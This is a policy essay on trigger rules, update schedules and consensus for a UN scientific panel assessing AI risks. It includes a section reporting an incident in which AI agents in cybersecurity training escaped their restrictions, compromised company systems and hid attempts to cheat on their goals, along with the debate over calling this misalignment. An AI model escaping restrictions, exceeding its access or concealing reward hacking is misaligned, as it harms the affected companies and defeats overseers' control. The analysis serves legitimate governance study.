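The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds most countries, contain the best-known rule of this kind. When national health officials learn of an urgent event, they have 48 hours to assess it using four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
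- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human influenza, a single case is enough. Officials answer the questions using judgement, so they can do so before anyone knows how many people are ill.

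After a government notifies WHO of an event, the Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency, with advice from a committee of outside experts, so the treaty has a low threshold for notifying WHO and a much higher one for declaring an emergency. Its weak point is that it relies on governments to report, and national reports can be late or incomplete, as The Global Observatory observes of such systems. WHO can therefore also act on unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to verify them.

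The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an EU agency, writes rapid risk assessments that are closer to what an AI body would produce. EU countries must send an alert within 24 hours of learning about a serious cross-border threat that needs a joint response, and ECDC can then write an assessment, often within a day or two. Under its 2011 guidance, authors judge probability and impact separately and rate the evidence as good, satisfactory or unsatisfactory. ECDC can still publish an assessment based on poor evidence, with the rating included so that readers can see how poor it is.

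The food-insecurity system classifies an area as in famine, the last of its five phases, when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger, alone or combined with disease. A separate committee of experts reviews the evidence before a famine classification. If data on one of the three measures are inadequate, the committee can still conclude on "reasonable evidence" that there is famine.

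Such precise thresholds are hard to dispute, but they can be slow. The death rate crosses its threshold only after many people have died, and in Somalia in 2011 about half of the estimated deaths came before famine was declared. The lower phases exist so that governments and aid agencies can act earlier. An AI rule that waited for a set number of victims would be slow for the same reason.

Of these rules, only the one in the EU's AI Act deals with AI. The Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts, separate from the UN Panel. In its call for members, the European Commission (2025) listed tasks such as advising on which general-purpose models pose systemic risk and helping national market surveillance authorities on request. Under Article 90, the experts can also send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses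 a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category.

An alert must state the facts and the reasons for it. The Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model, but Article 90 does not require it to do either, and there is no deadline. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, which suits an alert that only starts an inquiry but would be too low for a public briefing to 193 governments.

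| Part | Health Regulations | ECDC | Food-insecurity phases | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people watch | Outbreaks and other health events | Countries' alerts and ECDC's own monitoring | Food, malnutrition and deaths | General-purpose AI models |
| Threshold | Two yeses to four questions | A serious cross-border threat | Fixed numbers for famine | Reason to suspect a concrete risk |
| Who decides | The national government | ECDC and EU authorities | Analysts, with outside review for famine | The scientific panel |
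| Deadline | 48 hours to assess, 24 to notify | Often a day or two | None fixed | None fixed |
| Standard of evidence | Judgement based on early reports | Whatever exists, with a quality rating | Survey data, with a fallback for gaps | Stated facts and reasons |

AI incidents resemble disease outbreaks more than famines. Early accounts are incomplete, and researchers have no agreed unit for measuring their severity, so yes-or-no questions would probably work better than numerical thresholds for deciding when an incident should set off a briefing. Numerical thresholds make more sense for capabilities, which several organisations already test.

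### Missed events and false alarms

A lower threshold catches more of the events that matter but leads to more briefings about events that don't. As an invented example, suppose staff look at 100 events in a year, of which 10 deserve a briefing. A briefing on any of the other 90 is a false alarm and wastes one unit of work. Missing an important event does harm equal to *k* units of work, after subtracting the work that its briefing would have taken.

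| Threshold | Important events caught | Important events missed | False alarms | Briefings a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 + 6*k* |
| Medium | 7 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 5 + 3*k* |
| Low | 9 | 1 | 27 | 36 | 27 + *k* |

The high threshold is cheapest if *k* is below about 1.3, the medium threshold if *k* is between about 1.3 and 11, and the low threshold if *k* is above 11.

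The value of *k* depends partly on the schedule for ordinary updates, since readers eventually learn of a missed event from the next one. On average, they wait six weeks for a quarterly chapter and six months for a yearly one. If the harm grows in proportion to the wait, a subject with *k* = 3 on a quarterly schedule would have *k* = 12 on a yearly one, which is enough to justify the low threshold. Triggers are therefore most useful for subjects with infrequent updates, such as jobs or biological misuse in the sample timetable.

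False alarms are common even when staff rarely select unimportant events. At the medium threshold, staff select only 5 of the 90 unimportant events, or about 6%, but these account for 5 of the 12 briefings. If only two events in 100 deserved a briefing and staff were just as accurate, about four in five briefings would be false alarms, and busy officials would soon stop reading the briefings.

A two-step rule reduces the problem. Staff apply the low threshold and write a one-page note on each of the 36 events, at a tenth of the cost of a briefing. A small group of experts then reads the notes and chooses which events get a briefing. If the group picks eight of the nine important events and four of the 27 others, the body publishes 12 briefings, as many as with the medium threshold, but misses two important events instead of three. The total cost is 7.6 + 2*k*, which is lower than with the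 medium threshold whenever *k* is above 2.6. The Health Regulations have a similar structure, with many notifications and few emergencies.

Critics have faulted WHO both for overreacting and for acting too late. The first criticism followed its swine flu emergency, which it declared in April 2009, within days of the first reports, because the virus turned out to be milder than many had feared. The second concerned Ebola. Guinea reported an outbreak in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August, after almost 1,000 deaths. A written rule did not prevent either dispute, but it gave critics something definite to examine, including when officials knew enough to act.

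### The UN Panel's first thematic brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no comparable rule. The United Nations describes the panel as a "global early-warning system", and the panel promised briefs on "developments as they arise" in its preliminary report. Neither document specifies which developments would qualify.

The Panel chose the Hugging Face incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations escaped their restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, and the Panel published its brief 62 days later, on 21 September.

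An earlier brief would have had little information to draw on. Three days after the disclosure, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for OpenAI to explain how the incident happened. Helen Toner, the executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from it. OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August.

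The Panel therefore spent at most 26 days on the brief after the fuller account appeared, which was 36 days after the disclosure. Had it then taken only two days, as ECDC did, the brief would still have come out more than five weeks after the disclosure. Faster disclosure would have saved more time than faster writing. Even so, the brief came out about eight months before the Panel's next annual report is due.

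The date also coincided with the General Assembly's High-Level Week, so diplomats' schedules may have influenced it as much as the evidence did. A deadline fixed in advance would have removed the doubt about why that date was chosen.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the brief's sources on its web page as disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. METR's investigation matters most for credibility because it gave the Panel an account from outside the two companies, though METR presumably depended on them for access to the records.

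The brief is mainly about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. It explains how training can produce this, for example by rewarding a system that scores well without doing the task properly. More capable systems may be better at finding such loopholes and at hiding what they have done. In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio said that researchers had long feared losing control of a system that had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it to do so. He said all three conditions had now come together in a real system.

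The Panel also found that a failure at one company can affect others, including some abroad, and that each company or government sees too few incidents to recognise every pattern. This is a good argument for a shared evidence base. The brief makes no recommendations, but it looks for possible responses in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, which already use incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards.

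The brief separates what happened in 2026 from what might happen later, and it gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The Panel does not treat this uncertainty as reassuring because, although people stopped this activity, they might not be able to stop more capable agents.

The publicity was less careful than the brief. The press release stated that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" and quoted a Panel member, Qinghua Lu, on the need for new safeguards. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story, then presented the brief as a call for action, although it made no recommendations. The story did not mention that the brief was unedited or that it gave no probability for loss of control.

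The Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post later versions alongside it. At the end of September its web page still listed only that version, and there seem to be no reports of a revised version since.

The label matters because the text may have had less review than an annual report. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026, noted that thematic briefs generally receive less scientific scrutiny. A promise of later versions makes up for this only if someone produces them. The Panel could have printed a review date on the first version, such as 90 days after release, and then published either a revision or a short statement that nothing needed to change.

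### Four objections to the brief

Two weeks after the release, Tucker and colleagues published a critique of the choice of case, the framing, the remedies and the Panel's lack of transparency. The critics did not oppose quick reports in general. Two of them, Jason Tucker and Virginia Dignum, had helped write the 2025 submission by Dignum and colleagues, which asked for a UN panel that could issue rapid briefings.

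They asked why the Panel had chosen this incident and why it had treated it as a problem specific to AI agents. They thought the Panel was assuming that something new had gone wrong, when the cause might be a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct. They also thought the choice drew attention away from who had built the system and what incentives they had to secure it.

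The critics argued that the agents had done what they were built to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives an agent a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. Tucker and colleagues therefore called the incident corporate misbehaviour and rejected the term misalignment.

The two explanations overlap. An agent that takes harmful shortcuts because of how a company trained it is a standard example of what researchers call misalignment. Both sides agree that the company's choices produced the behaviour, and the press release described overlooked cybersecurity practices as the "immediate lesson". They disagree about whether better security and the threat of lawsuits would be enough to prevent a repeat. The critics' emphasis is right if they would be, but if agents will learn to get around better security too, those measures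 are necessary but not sufficient. One incident cannot settle this, which is a reason the brief should have given the corporate explanation more space.

The critics also objected to language that makes AI agents sound like people. The brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. But Tucker and colleagues found passages that seemed inconsistent with this, including one about agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the good of the group. They warned against treating the text that models produce as evidence of intentions.

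This criticism is fair for the "willingly" passage, which describes a motive. It applies less to the finding that agents hid their attempts to cheat, because investigators can check whether a system behaves differently when it is less likely to get caught. The answer matters for security whether or not the system has intentions.

Tucker and colleagues wanted the brief to give more weight to legal liability as a remedy. The brief describes civil liability as one established way to make those responsible pay, but raises problems with proving causation, defining reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one company. The critics saw this as a preference for technical fixes. The Panel's mandate is a partial defense, since it does not allow the Panel to prescribe policy. Still, officials are most likely to consider the options that a brief covers at length, so a neutral brief would need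 to examine the difficulties of technical safeguards as closely as those of liability.

The complaint about opacity goes back to July, when Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. The Panel had not published its members' interests either. It also had not explained how it selected and ranked topics, so readers could not tell whether the prominence of catastrophic risk reflected the evidence or the research interests of leading members. The critics said that none of this was evidence of improper influence.

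The UN General Assembly resolution explains part of the gap. It requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their term, but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. The Council on Foreign Relations counted four of the 40 members with primary positions at large US technology companies. Four days after the brief came out, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers of a brief about an OpenAI incident would reasonably want to know which members took part in choosing and writing it, and whether any had stepped aside.

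The Panel does not seem to have replied publicly to the October critique. The acknowledgement that Ahmed reported came before the critique and concerned conflicts of interest, not the questions about case selection or framing.

### Would a published rule have answered the critics?

Suppose that in the spring of 2026 the Panel had adopted four questions modelled on those in the Health Regulations. Was the harm serious, or could it easily have been? Was the event different from those in the last annual report? Did it affect more than one organisation or country? Could it happen again with systems already in use? The table applies these invented questions to the Hugging Face incident and two invented events.

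| Event | Serious? | New? | More than one organisation or country? | Could recur? | Yeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in several countries | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| A welfare agency's software wrongly stops payments to 20,000 families | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |

Someone could dispute that the harm at Hugging Face was serious, but the incident would still meet three of the criteria. It would qualify under most plausible versions of the rule, so the Panel could have justified taking up this case.

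The answer to why the Panel took up no other events depends on how many yeses are required. With a threshold of two, as in the Health Regulations, it would have had to write about all three events. With a threshold of four, it would have written only about Hugging Face. The novelty question also makes familiar harms less likely to qualify, and Tucker and colleagues thought the preliminary report had neglected harms of that kind. If the rule dropped that question and required two yeses from the remaining three, the welfare case would still qualify. With a published rule, people would therefore argue about the wording of the questions instead of single cases. That is an improvement, because critics could object before an incident, when nobody knew which company or theory of AI risk the rule would favour.

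Readers would also need to see the events that the Panel passed over, and there could be many. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all major AI companies. METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. If the Panel kept a similar public log, with its answers to the four questions for each event, anyone could check whether it applied the questions consistently.

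No selection rule would have settled the dispute over framing. METR's proposed investigations would focus on what drove the agents' behaviour, while Tucker and colleagues wanted to know what drove the company's. A standard outline could require every brief to have one section on the system's behaviour and another on the decisions, security practices and incentives of the people who ran it, though authors could still favour one explanation.

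The Panel could probably adopt such a rule without a new resolution because, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains, governments left its working methods largely undefined. The Panel should remain free to write about important events that the questions miss, and should publish its reasons each time it departs from the rule.

A harder problem is that the rule would depend on companies disclosing incidents. If every disclosure could lead to a UN brief, some companies might disclose less, or describe incidents in ways that kept them below the threshold. WHO can ask a government to verify a rumour and expect a first reply within 24 hours, but the Panel has no such power over companies. It could still count credible reports from outsiders towards the threshold, send the company questions, and publish the date of the request and any reply. A company could then not prevent a brief by staying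 silent, though the Panel would have to give its findings a lower confidence rating if it did.

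## Keeping separately updated parts consistent

When a body updates its chapters on separate schedules, nobody reviews the whole assessment as a single text. Critics can object that the chapters will stop fitting together. Their argument has four steps:

1. Judgements about risk depend on findings about what AI systems can do and how well safeguards work.
2. If authors revise chapters separately, the chapters will sometimes rest on different facts.
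3. Readers cannot tell which chapters are current.
4. A partly updated assessment may therefore mislead readers more than an old report with a single date.

### A cyber chapter left behind

In an invented example, a body publishes an assessment in November that uses findings up to September. In March, it revises the chapter on capabilities but not the one on cyber risk. According to the new text, the best AI agents break into 60% of simulated company networks, up from 30%, and the price of an attempt has fallen from $2,000 to $200. The table tracks six sentences from the cyber chapter.

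| Sentence in the cyber chapter | Basis | Status after the March revision |
|---|---|---|
| In September, the best agents broke into 30% of simulated networks. | A dated test result | Still true |
| The best agents fail against most networks. | The September success rate | False |
| A successful attack costs about $6,700 on average. | The price of an attempt divided by the success rate | False: about $330 |
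| Small firms are unlikely targets. | The cost of an attack, compared with the $5,000 that criminals might gain | No longer follows |
| Safeguards stop 90% of requests for help with attacks. | Tests of September's models | Unknown until someone tests the new models |
| Most intruders get in with stolen passwords. | Incident reports | Unaffected |

An editor who checked every number in the chapter would find the $6,700 figure. The claim that agents fail against most networks contains no number, but it is clearly about the success rate. The sentence about small firms is easier to miss because it mentions neither the success rate nor the cost of an attack, so only someone who knew the reasoning behind it would think to check it. The first sentence remains true because it includes a date, which is a good reason to write test results in the past tense.

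### Where the argument holds

The first step holds for most of the cyber chapter, since four of its six sentences need review. It holds less well for other subjects. A chapter on energy use, for example, depends more on how many data centres companies build than on test scores.

The second step is also right, and a body can calculate how often the problem will arise. In the sample timetable, authors update the capabilities chapter every three months and the chapter on biological misuse every six, so for half the year the biological chapter relies on an earlier version of the capabilities chapter. The chapter on jobs, which is updated yearly, does so for three-quarters of the year. These shares are upper limits, because many updates will change nothing that the other chapters use.

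Printing an evidence cut-off date on every chapter completes part of the third step. Readers can see that the cyber chapter stops in September, but not which conclusions have failed since then. Few readers would work out for themselves that cheaper attacks put small firms at risk.

The fourth step seems wrong at first, because a reader of the old assessment in March gets two outdated chapters, while a reader of the partly revised one gets at least the capabilities right. Dated reports also become unreliable through age alone, like the medical reviews that were out of date within two years. And a single review of the whole text does not guarantee consistency. In the UN Panel's July report, the summary and the report's own chart gave different doubling times.

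But a partial update can make things worse when two changes offset each other. Suppose that the companies have also improved their safeguards since September, so that only 5% of harmful requests get through instead of 10%, but the safeguards chapter is not due for revision until August. A reader estimates the overall success rate of misuse by multiplying the share of requests that get through by the share of attacks that work:

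| What the reader has | Requests that get through | Attacks that work | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The November assessment | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| The same assessment with new capabilities chapter | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| The true figures in March | 5% | 60% | 3% |

The old report is right by luck, and the partly updated one is wrong by a factor of two. If safeguards let through half as many requests as before and the agents' success rate has risen less than fourfold, updating capabilities alone makes the estimate less accurate. If safeguards had become weaker, updating capabilities alone would have made it more accurate.

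So the objection is strongest when findings push risk in opposite directions. Findings about capabilities and safeguards often do, because developers work on both. This is a weakness in the sample timetable, which updates capabilities twice as often as safeguards. Adding a short safeguards update in May and November would fix it, but would raise the number of updates from eight to ten a year.

### Drifting definitions and lost comparisons

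Besides contradicting each other, separately updated chapters can define the same term differently. If the capabilities authors count an attack as successful only when it works on the first attempt, and the cyber authors allow ten attempts, the two chapters could correctly give the same agent success rates of 30% and 97% (1 − 0.7^10, if the attempts are independent).

Official definitions of AI have changed over time. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares four of them. The OECD changed "human-defined objectives" in its 2019 definition to "explicit or implicit objectives" in 2023. The EU's AI Act kept the newer phrase but restored the statement that people design AI systems to operate with some autonomy. The UN Panel's July 2026 report mentions neither objectives nor design. Salvaggio argues that the changes hide developers' responsibility,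 but that reading is contested, and some of the changes may simply reflect newer technology. Whatever the reason, someone comparing reports from 2019 and 2026 would be comparing different definitions, even though experts had carefully reviewed the documents.

Staff turnover adds to the risk. The original proposal for living reviews, *Living Systematic Reviews* (2014), predicted that author teams would change over time and called for them to maintain an institutional memory. A written record of methods provides part of that memory. Heron and colleagues advise teams to put any change into a new version of the protocol before starting the next update.

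Being able to compare risks between years matters most to governments that want to know whether their policies work. In a September 2025 article for The Global Observatory, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs asked how anyone could tell whether AI policy was having the desired effect without comparing levels of risk from one year to the next. She called for "backward compatibility" in the UN Panel's reports and argued that even a first report should measure risks in a way that later reports can repeat.

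Results are hard to compare across updates when the tests themselves have to be replaced. Once the best models score close to 100%, a test can no longer show improvement, and its replacement starts a new series of scores. One solution is to run the old and new tests on the same models for one round, so that readers can see how much of any jump comes from the change of test. This requires a second set of test runs each time a measure changes.

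### Conclusions that reverse

Frequent updates can also produce conclusions that authors later have to withdraw. Some reversals are justified because models have changed or someone has found a mistake. Others happen because the authors looked at the data too many times.

Suppose researchers are running trials on whether help from AI makes novices better at planning cyberattacks, and in truth it makes no difference. At each update, the authors pool all the data so far. They report an effect if a difference that large would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. With one look at the data, they have a 5% chance of a false positive. Each further look gives chance another opportunity. A table in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, by the statistician Stuart Pocock, gives the overall risk for equally spaced looks:

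| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Five separate experiments would give a 23% risk of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^5). The figure for five looks is lower because each look includes the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. Newer simulations fit the table. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found false positives in 37.6% of simulated studies with 100 looks. The spacing of the looks makes some difference. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) found a rate of 16.5% in simulations with five unevenly spaced looks, after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 observations.

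The same problem builds up more slowly in a yearly report. The risk reaches 14% with the fifth yearly edition, a level that a quarterly chapter reaches in a year. After five years and 20 looks, the quarterly chapter's risk is 25%.

Medical statisticians have several standard corrections. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe the main ones for a trial with five planned looks:

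| Method | Rule for reporting an effect |
|---|---|
| Pocock | *p* below about 0.016 at every look |
| Peto | *p* below 0.001 at the first four looks and 0.05 at the last |
| O'Brien-Fleming | Very strict at first, relaxing to about 0.04 at the last look |
| Alpha spending | A total error budget of 5%, divided among looks whose dates can move |

Testing the data more often requires a stricter significance threshold for each test. For ten tests, a constant threshold of 1.07% keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

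The first three methods need a fixed number of looks, and alpha spending needs a planned total amount of data. A chapter that authors expect to update indefinitely has neither. Statisticians have developed e-values for this, which work like the balance of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the claim that there is no effect. If the claim is true and the bets are fair, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. Authors can therefore report an effect whenever the e-value reaches 20. In the simulation with five uneven looks, this kind of test gave false positives in 3.1% of cases, even though it checked continuously. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) adapted the method to living reviews.

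All these corrections make real effects slower to confirm. Simmonds, Salanti and colleagues (2017) reanalysed 23 trials of a treatment for bleeding ulcers, adding one trial at a time. The ordinary test found a benefit after four trials. Two corrected methods needed 10 or 11 trials, and two others needed 16 or 17. The full set of trials suggested that the treatment halved the risk, so here the corrections would only have delayed a correct answer. Simmonds and colleagues also note that one or two updates raise the risk of error only modestly.

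A Cochrane expert panel decided against such methods for most reviews. Schmid and Chandler report the panel's reasons in *Should Cochrane apply error-adjustment methods when conducting repeated meta-analyses?* The panel held that a review should give the best current estimate and its uncertainty, without sorting effects into "significant" and "non-significant". It also reasoned that review authors do not control when new trials appear, and that different readers use the same review for different decisions.

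This advice suits most AI chapters because few of their conclusions come from significance tests. A sentence such as "agents succeeded in 60% of attacks, with a likely range of 45% to 75%" remains useful after any number of updates. The advice works less well when a body must make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a measured capability has crossed the threshold for a briefing. If staff check a noisy measurement every month, it will eventually cross the threshold by chance, so a capability trigger should include a correction for repeated checks.

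Corrections of this kind don't remove the bias caused by the timing of studies. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* explains that early results can influence whether researchers run further studies, so the number of studies available depends partly on what the first ones found. Striking results may also come out sooner. Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis*, warn that an early analysis can overestimate an effect for this reason, and suggest naming in advance the studies to wait for. In an AI report, chapter writers could similarly wait for one independent test before using a developer's launch-day results to change a conclusion.

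### Experience with climate, biodiversity and medicine

The IPCC has long published its assessments in parts. As Carbon Brief's *Q&A* explains, three working groups report separately on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it, and a synthesis report then summarises their work. In the last completed cycle, the working-group reports came out between August 2021 and April 2022, and the synthesis report followed in March 2023. The synthesis report also drew on three special reports, according to the IPCC's *Synthesis Report* page, and its core writers came from the teams that had written the earlier reports. They were therefore well placed to notice when one group's conclusion depended on another group's findings.

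The IPCC's example supports publishing in parts, but its pace would be too slow for AI. Its synthesis report came 19 months after the first working-group report. In that time, a measure that doubles every 3.6 months would grow almost fortyfold.

Coordinating the parts has also become harder. In February 2025, governments agreed on the outlines of the next three working-group reports but not on when to publish them, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Some wanted the reports in time for a review of climate action in 2028, while others feared that a tight schedule would make it harder for developing countries to take part. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) described positions as still entrenched in October. The dispute is partly political, but a shared deadline for several reports also gives governments more to disagree about.

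IPBES does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate. An independent panel reviewed its first work programme in *Report on the review of the Platform* (2019). Assessments took two to three years, and the United States finished a national plan for pollinators before IPBES had completed its own assessment of them. The panel recommended a rolling programme with no fixed end, and suggested keeping the state of knowledge on key issues up to date instead of starting again each time. Governments adopted a rolling programme that May, according to IISD's *IPBES 7 Adopts Global Assessment, Work Programme up to 2030* (2019).

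In the draft programme from IPBES (2019), however, "rolling" meant starting with a limited number of topics and adding others later. Each assessment was still a single report, so IPBES has not tested whether chapters remain consistent when authors revise them separately.

IPBES evidently found it easier to agree on common measures than to follow up on them. One of its task forces had recommended core indicators for use in most assessments, so that results would be comparable. The reviewers found that nobody had analysed whether authors used the indicators, and they found no evidence of a working system for storing the assessments' data.

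Stott, Tshidada and colleagues (2025), in *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030*, found that running several assessments at once put particular stress on every part of IPBES and on its national contacts. Some people were also concerned about fast-track assessments with fewer opportunities for review. The reviewers recommended spacing out the expert panel's tasks and giving it a stronger role in keeping the work coherent. Their evidence came mainly from interviews, documents and a survey with 195 responses, so it shows where people felt strain but doesn't measure how often the assessments contradicted one another.

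Living guidelines, medical recommendations revised as evidence arrives, have the same problem as the cyber chapter. Each recommendation depends on a review, which may change before the recommendation does. Seidler and colleagues describe how a World Health Organization working group addressed this during the Covid pandemic. The group planned its analyses of treatment trials before the results were known, and the organisation coordinated publication of the analyses with its guideline so that doctors could read the new evidence and advice together. The arrangement required trial teams to share results early, which AI companies may be less willing to do.

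### Remedies and their price

The most direct remedy for contradictions is to extend the evidence base's links between findings and conclusions across chapters, and to use software to flag every conclusion that a changed finding affects. In the cyber example, the sentence about small firms would carry a notice that the cost of an attack had changed in March and that the authors had not yet reviewed the conclusion.

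Checking the conclusions that depend on updated findings seems manageable. Suppose each update changes five findings, and each finding supports three conclusions elsewhere. Staff would have 15 conclusions to check per update, which at half an hour each and eight updates a year would take 60 hours. Recording the links is harder, since software cannot flag a dependence that the authors forgot to record. The 2019 IPBES review describes a similar system for science in general called ScienceBrief, a website that the University of East Anglia launched in 2018, where experts mark whether a new paper supports or refutes a statement from an existing assessment.

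Agreeing on a shared glossary is harder than writing one. IPCC authors, for instance, all use "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. A body assessing AI risks could keep its definitions fixed for a year and change them only in the synthesis edition, which would give key figures under both the old and new definitions. Authors would sometimes have to work for months with a definition they already considered out of date.

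Cochrane's handbook for review authors uses version numbers and a change log to track updates to individual chapters. The log, *Versions and changes*, records that version 6.1, in 2020, replaced only chapters 14 and 20 and left the rest at version 6. One change corrected a missing word. Under the old wording, authors would classify evidence as having "no limitation" if they found a reason to downgrade it, rather than if they found no reason. Because the log prints both wordings, anyone who had used the old chapter could see the error.

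The log is less helpful when it mixes important and trivial changes. For example, the entry for version 6.4 lists several authors stepping down alongside a correction to a table that had given a risk difference as 40% instead of −4%. The change log for an AI assessment should list changed conclusions first. This takes an editor a few minutes per update and saves each reader more time than that.

Version identifiers take almost no effort to add, but they have to be unique. Cochrane's log has two entries for version 6.5.1, one from 2025 and one from 2026, and the chapter by Seidler and colleagues has the same number and is dated November 2026. A citation of "version 6.5.1" could therefore refer to different texts. Each chapter of an AI assessment needs its own version number and a permanent link to the exact text.

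Another option is to hold back changes and release them together. Under Cochrane's rules (2021), editors update the handbook every August. If they approve a change earlier, they flag the affected passage and link it to a description of what will change. This keeps the text consistent and warns readers of pending changes, but the main text may stay wrong for up to a year. That delay is acceptable for advice on statistical methods but too long for cyber risk.

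A yearly synthesis edition would take more work than any other remedy, but it is the only one that makes someone read the whole assessment. All the authors would have to use the same evidence cut-off, and updates to single chapters would have to stop while reviewers compared the chapters. Six chapters make 15 pairs, so if two people spent a day on each pair, the comparison would take 30 person-days, before any rewriting. The edition would also provide the fixed yearly point that Fournier-Tombs wanted for comparisons. On its own, it would be too slow to protect readers of the cyber chapter. A contradiction that arose in March would remain until the following February, so the body would still need flags for the eleven months in between.

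## Getting experts and governments to agree on frequent updates

Someone has to agree to each update and to the yearly synthesis edition before publication. If governments had to approve each chapter the way they approve climate reports, a body could write chapters quarterly but would struggle to publish them on time.

### Three meanings of consensus

Consensus can mean that authors agree about the evidence. It can also mean that governments have accepted the text, usually after reading drafts and asking for changes, or that they have endorsed the finished report by putting their names to it. A report can have one of these without the others.

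| Kind of consensus | How it slows publication | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among authors | Contested findings need long discussion | Confidence that a finding is more than one person's opinion |
| Acceptance by governments | Officials must read and negotiate the final draft | Officials who know the text and cannot easily disown it |
| Endorsement of a published text | Hardly at all, unless publication waits for signatures | Attention, and political cover for ministers who cite the report |

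The UN Panel's members needed a lot of time to reach agreement. The co-chairs described the process to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The Panel had split into seven working groups, and most members attended two or three meetings a week. Maria Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. But she said that 40 scientists who must agree will "build toward the center", so governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

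Authors may find it harder to agree on AI than on climate. Bengio told a session in February that AI scientists don't always agree on what to expect, or even on how to interpret existing research (Digital Watch, *Why science matters in global AI governance*, 2026). Compromise wording can also leave something out. Salvaggio argues that the Panel was trying to be neutral when it left the people who design AI out of its definition of AI, but that the result was political.

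One way to save time is to ask authors to agree on less. Morse and colleagues suggested that reports on AI should present all credible positions on an issue. Authors would then only have to agree that a position is credible, which is easier than agreeing that it is right. The AI Safety Report did something similar by presenting the forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters side by side. The method works less well when a government needs a single answer, for example on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

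### Who has the last word

Existing bodies give governments very different amounts of control over the text. The table draws partly on *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which compared several of these bodies. UNSCEAR is the UN's scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation.

| Assessment | What governments do | Who decides on the text |
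|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Approve the summary for policymakers line by line | Scientists write it, but 195 governments must approve the summary |
| IPBES | Help set the scope and approve the summary in less detail | Scientists write it, but member governments must approve the summary |
| UNSCEAR | Supply data, commission reports and review drafts | A scientific committee with members from 31 countries |
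| AI Safety Report | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The chair |
| UN Panel | Appoint the members | The 40 members |

The IPCC's rule helps its findings feed unusually directly into national and international policy. Governments that have argued over every line of a summary find it hard to dismiss later. But the process typically takes five to seven years, and Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

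Line-by-line approval takes so much work because even rare objections add up across 195 governments. As a rough calculation, suppose each government has a one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting to any given sentence, independently of the others. At least one government would then object to about 18% of sentences (1 − 0.999^195), or 53 in a summary of 300. If delegates settled each objection in half an hour, they would need almost 27 hours. That is reasonable once every several years, but under the sample timetable for separate chapters, delegates would have to meet every three months.

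Waiting for government approval would also cancel much of the benefit of frequent updates. If approval took two months, the average age of the evidence in a quarterly chapter would rise from 3.5 months to 5.5. The evidence in a half-yearly chapter published without approval would be newer, at five months on average.

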